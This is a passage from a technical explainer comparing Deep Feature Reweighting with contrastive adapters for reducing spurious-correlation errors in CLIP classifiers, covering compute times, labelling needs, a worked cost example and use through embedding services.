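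$$\ell(a)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{\hat f(a)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau}}{e^{\hat f(a)\cdot\hat f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{\hat f(a)\cdot\hat f(m)/\tau}}$$

Lowering this loss moves the anchor towards the positives and away from the negatives. For a waterbird in a forest, the positives would mostly be waterbirds on water, and the negatives would include landbirds in forests. Each training step also applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to a separate batch, in which misclassified images appear as often as correctly classified ones. The cross-entropy loss keeps the adapted embeddings close to the text embeddings of their classes.

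On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré replaced the zero-shot predictions with the clusters they also used to infer groups for DFR. On Waterbirds, the adapter worked much better with these clusters than DFR did.

The comparisons require a lot of computation at each step. With the default of 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives, the adapter processes 4,097 embeddings for a single anchor, compared with 128 in the cross-entropy batch. Much of this computation may be unnecessary, because in tests with CLIP's ResNet-50, using more positives and negatives helped only a little, and even one of each gave a substantially higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification.

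Tuning multiplies the training time, and adapters have more settings to tune than DFR, which has only the strength of the penalty. Zhang and Ré tried three learning rates and three values of weight decay for their adapters, and also varied the numbers of positives, negatives and neighbours. One run on the Waterbirds embeddings from ResNet-50 took about 30 minutes on a Tesla P100, a GPU from 2016, so trying all nine pairs of learning rate and weight decay would take about four and a half hours.

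The sampling strategy may need tuning as well. With ResNet-50 embeddings, Zhang and Ré found that choosing anchors and negatives as described above, rather than randomly, raised worst-group accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7% on Waterbirds and from 51.4% to 90.0% on CelebA. On Living-17, where the training groups are about the same size, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 62.0%. A user who doesn't know how skewed the data are would need some group labels to choose between the two strategies.

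### Measured training times

*FairerCLIP* compares several methods on one machine, using ViT-L/14.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| FairerCLIP | 32 seconds | 222 seconds |
| DFR, subsampling | 128 seconds | 1,878 seconds |
| ERM probe | 157 seconds | 2,437 seconds |
| Contrastive adapter | 1,202 seconds | 20,602 seconds |

The contrastive adapter took 9 times as long as DFR on Waterbirds and 11 times as long on CelebA, where it took almost six hours. But the DFR times are surprisingly long for a method that fits a linear head to a small set of vectors.

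Embedding the images can't account for most of DFR's time. FairerCLIP finished within 32 seconds on Waterbirds and 222 seconds on CelebA. If every method's time includes embedding, that step took no longer than this, which leaves at least 96 and 1,656 seconds, respectively, for DFR itself.

Gradient training over many epochs is a more likely explanation. Zhang and Ré trained their probes and adapters for up to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, so training for half as many epochs should take about 17 times as long. In the *FairerCLIP* table, the ratio is 17 for the contrastive adapter, 16 for the ERM probe and 15 for DFR. If the ERM probe also used batches of 128, each step took about 40 milliseconds on both datasets. Updating a linear layer with about 1,500 weights takes a tiny fraction of that, so most of the time was probably overhead,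 such as loading data and checking accuracy.

The original version of DFR should be much faster. Its Waterbirds reweighting set is a 532 × 768 array, or about 409,000 numbers. Even 10,000 passes through it, at two multiplications per number, take about 8 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few seconds. The whole procedure needs 17 fits, seven to choose the penalty and ten for the final average, so it should take about a minute without a GPU. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining a last layer on 1.2 million stored embeddings took minutes on one GPU. The true gap between DFR and contrastive adapters is therefore probably larger than the one in the table.

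Embedding the images is likely the slowest step in DFR, but DFR has fewer images to embed than an adapter does. On CelebA, DFR needs embeddings of the 19,867 validation images, while an adapter also needs embeddings of the 162,770 training images. At an assumed 200 images per second, embedding takes under two minutes for DFR and about 15 minutes for the adapter.

### Which labels each method needs

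DFR uses group labels to fit the last layer. A contrastive adapter uses them only for tuning, but it needs class labels for a larger training set.

On the standard benchmarks, the adapter saves no annotation, because it is tuned on the same validation set that DFR uses. It would save labels only if it could work with a smaller group-labelled set than DFR, or with none. This may be possible, because Zhang and Ré's tuning led to the same settings for Waterbirds and CelebA, apart from the maximum number of epochs. A user with similarly skewed data could try those settings without tuning, but would still need group labels to check whether they worked.

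Contrastive adapters can also learn from small training sets. Zhang and Ré cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 images and kept the original proportions, which left one image in the smallest group. An adapter trained on this set still had worst-group accuracy 20.8 points higher than zero-shot classification. If DFR used a group-balanced set drawn from the same 100 images, it would have only four images to train on, one from each group.

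The adapter was still far less accurate than when trained on all 4,795 images. Adding 20.8 points to the zero-shot scores in the main results gives about 57% for ResNet-50 or 47% for ViT-L/14, compared with 83.7% and 86.9% after full training. If Zhang and Ré chose the stopping point on the full validation set, as in their other experiments, they tuned the adapter using group labels for 133 waterbirds on land, although its training data included only one such image.

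Zhang and Ré compared the adapter with Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that retrains a whole ResNet-50 using a few group labels. They reported that the adapter was 42.6 points ahead with 100 training images and 25.9 points ahead with 250. The 42.6-point lead doesn't quite fit their report that the retrained network was 17.6 points below zero-shot classification, which would make the lead 38.4 points. Either way, training a small adapter on frozen features worked much better than retraining a whole network on so few images.

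### A priced example

Suppose that a label costs 5 cents, an hour of GPU time costs $2, and the dataset is the size of CelebA, which has 162,770 training images and 19,867 validation images. A label here is the answer to one question about one image, such as whether the person is blond.

For DFR, annotators record the hair colour of everyone in the validation set, then the gender of the 3,056 blond people and of 400 others, for a total of 23,323 labels. The adapter uses the same labels for tuning and also needs the hair colour of everyone in the training set. The example calculates computing time using the CelebA times from *FairerCLIP*, with one run for DFR and nine for the adapter.

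| Cost | DFR | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, if none exist yet | $1,166 | $9,305 |
| Labels, if hair colour is already known | $173 | $173 |
| GPU time for training | $1 | $103 |

If no labels exist, annotation makes up about 99% of the adapter's cost and nearly all of DFR's. Overall, DFR costs about an eighth as much because it doesn't use the training set.

If the hair colours are already known, the two methods need the same labels, and the adapter costs $102 more to train. Computing then makes up more than a third of the adapter's total cost. A single adapter run costs about $11, the same as 229 labels, so an adapter with fixed settings and no group labels would be the cheapest option. The user would save about $160 compared with DFR but would not know the adapter's accuracy on blond men.

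At these prices, an hour of GPU time costs as much as 40 labels. If each label needed a specialist and cost $5, an hour of GPU time would cost less than half a label, and the choice between methods would depend almost entirely on annotation costs. But group labels may be free when existing records contain the attribute, as hospital records often do for a patient's sex. DFR is then cheap even if experts have to supply the class labels, because it needs relatively few of them.

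### Running costs and new tasks

After training, the two methods need practically the same amount of computation to run, and neither noticeably slows CLIP down. ViT-L/14 performs roughly 80 billion multiplications to embed one image, because it applies about 300 million weights at each of 257 positions. The adapter adds about 200,000 multiplications and the linear head about 1,500.

Zhang and Ré also tested a method that needs no training, the nearest-neighbour lookup behind TIP-Adapter. It gives each new image the class of the most similar training image. On CelebA, this means comparing the new image's embedding with 162,770 stored ones, which takes about 125 million multiplications, or less than 0.2% of the encoder's computation. However, the lookup's worst-group accuracy was on average 30.4 points lower than that of contrastive adapters.

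Each new task requires a new head or a new adapter, but the stored embeddings can be reused. A hundred two-class heads for ViT-L/14 have 153,800 parameters, fewer than one adapter. An adapter classifies with CLIP's text embeddings, so a user could type in new class names without retraining it. However, there is little reason to expect it to work well on new classes, because it was trained only to move image embeddings towards the old ones.

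Labels for the spurious attribute can also serve several tasks. In the priced example, labelling gender across the validation set would cost $993 once, and the same labels could help to balance heads for smiling, eyeglasses or hair colour. For each new task, DFR would need another $993 of class labels. An adapter would need the same class labels for tuning, plus $8,139 of class labels for its training set, so DFR's savings grow with the number of tasks.

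### Access through an embedding service

Some companies keep a model's weights private and offer only an online interface that returns embeddings. Zhang and Ré give this as a reason to prefer methods that work on embeddings alone. DFR and contrastive adapters can do this, unlike fine-tuning the encoder or prompt tuning, which learns new inputs for the text encoder. Zhu and colleagues point out that prompt tuning has to run the text encoder forwards and backwards during training, which is also why it takes more computation than a linear head.

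DFR requires slightly less from the embedding service than an adapter does. An adapter needs text embeddings of the class names, so the service must offer a matching text encoder. DFR's linear head learns its class weights from the images and works with any image encoder. If the service charges per image, DFR is also cheaper to set up. In the CelebA example, it requires embedding 19,867 images, compared with 182,637 for the adapter. The user would have to pay the same charge again whenever the company replaced its model, because a head or adapter fitted to the old embeddings would generally not work on the new ones.
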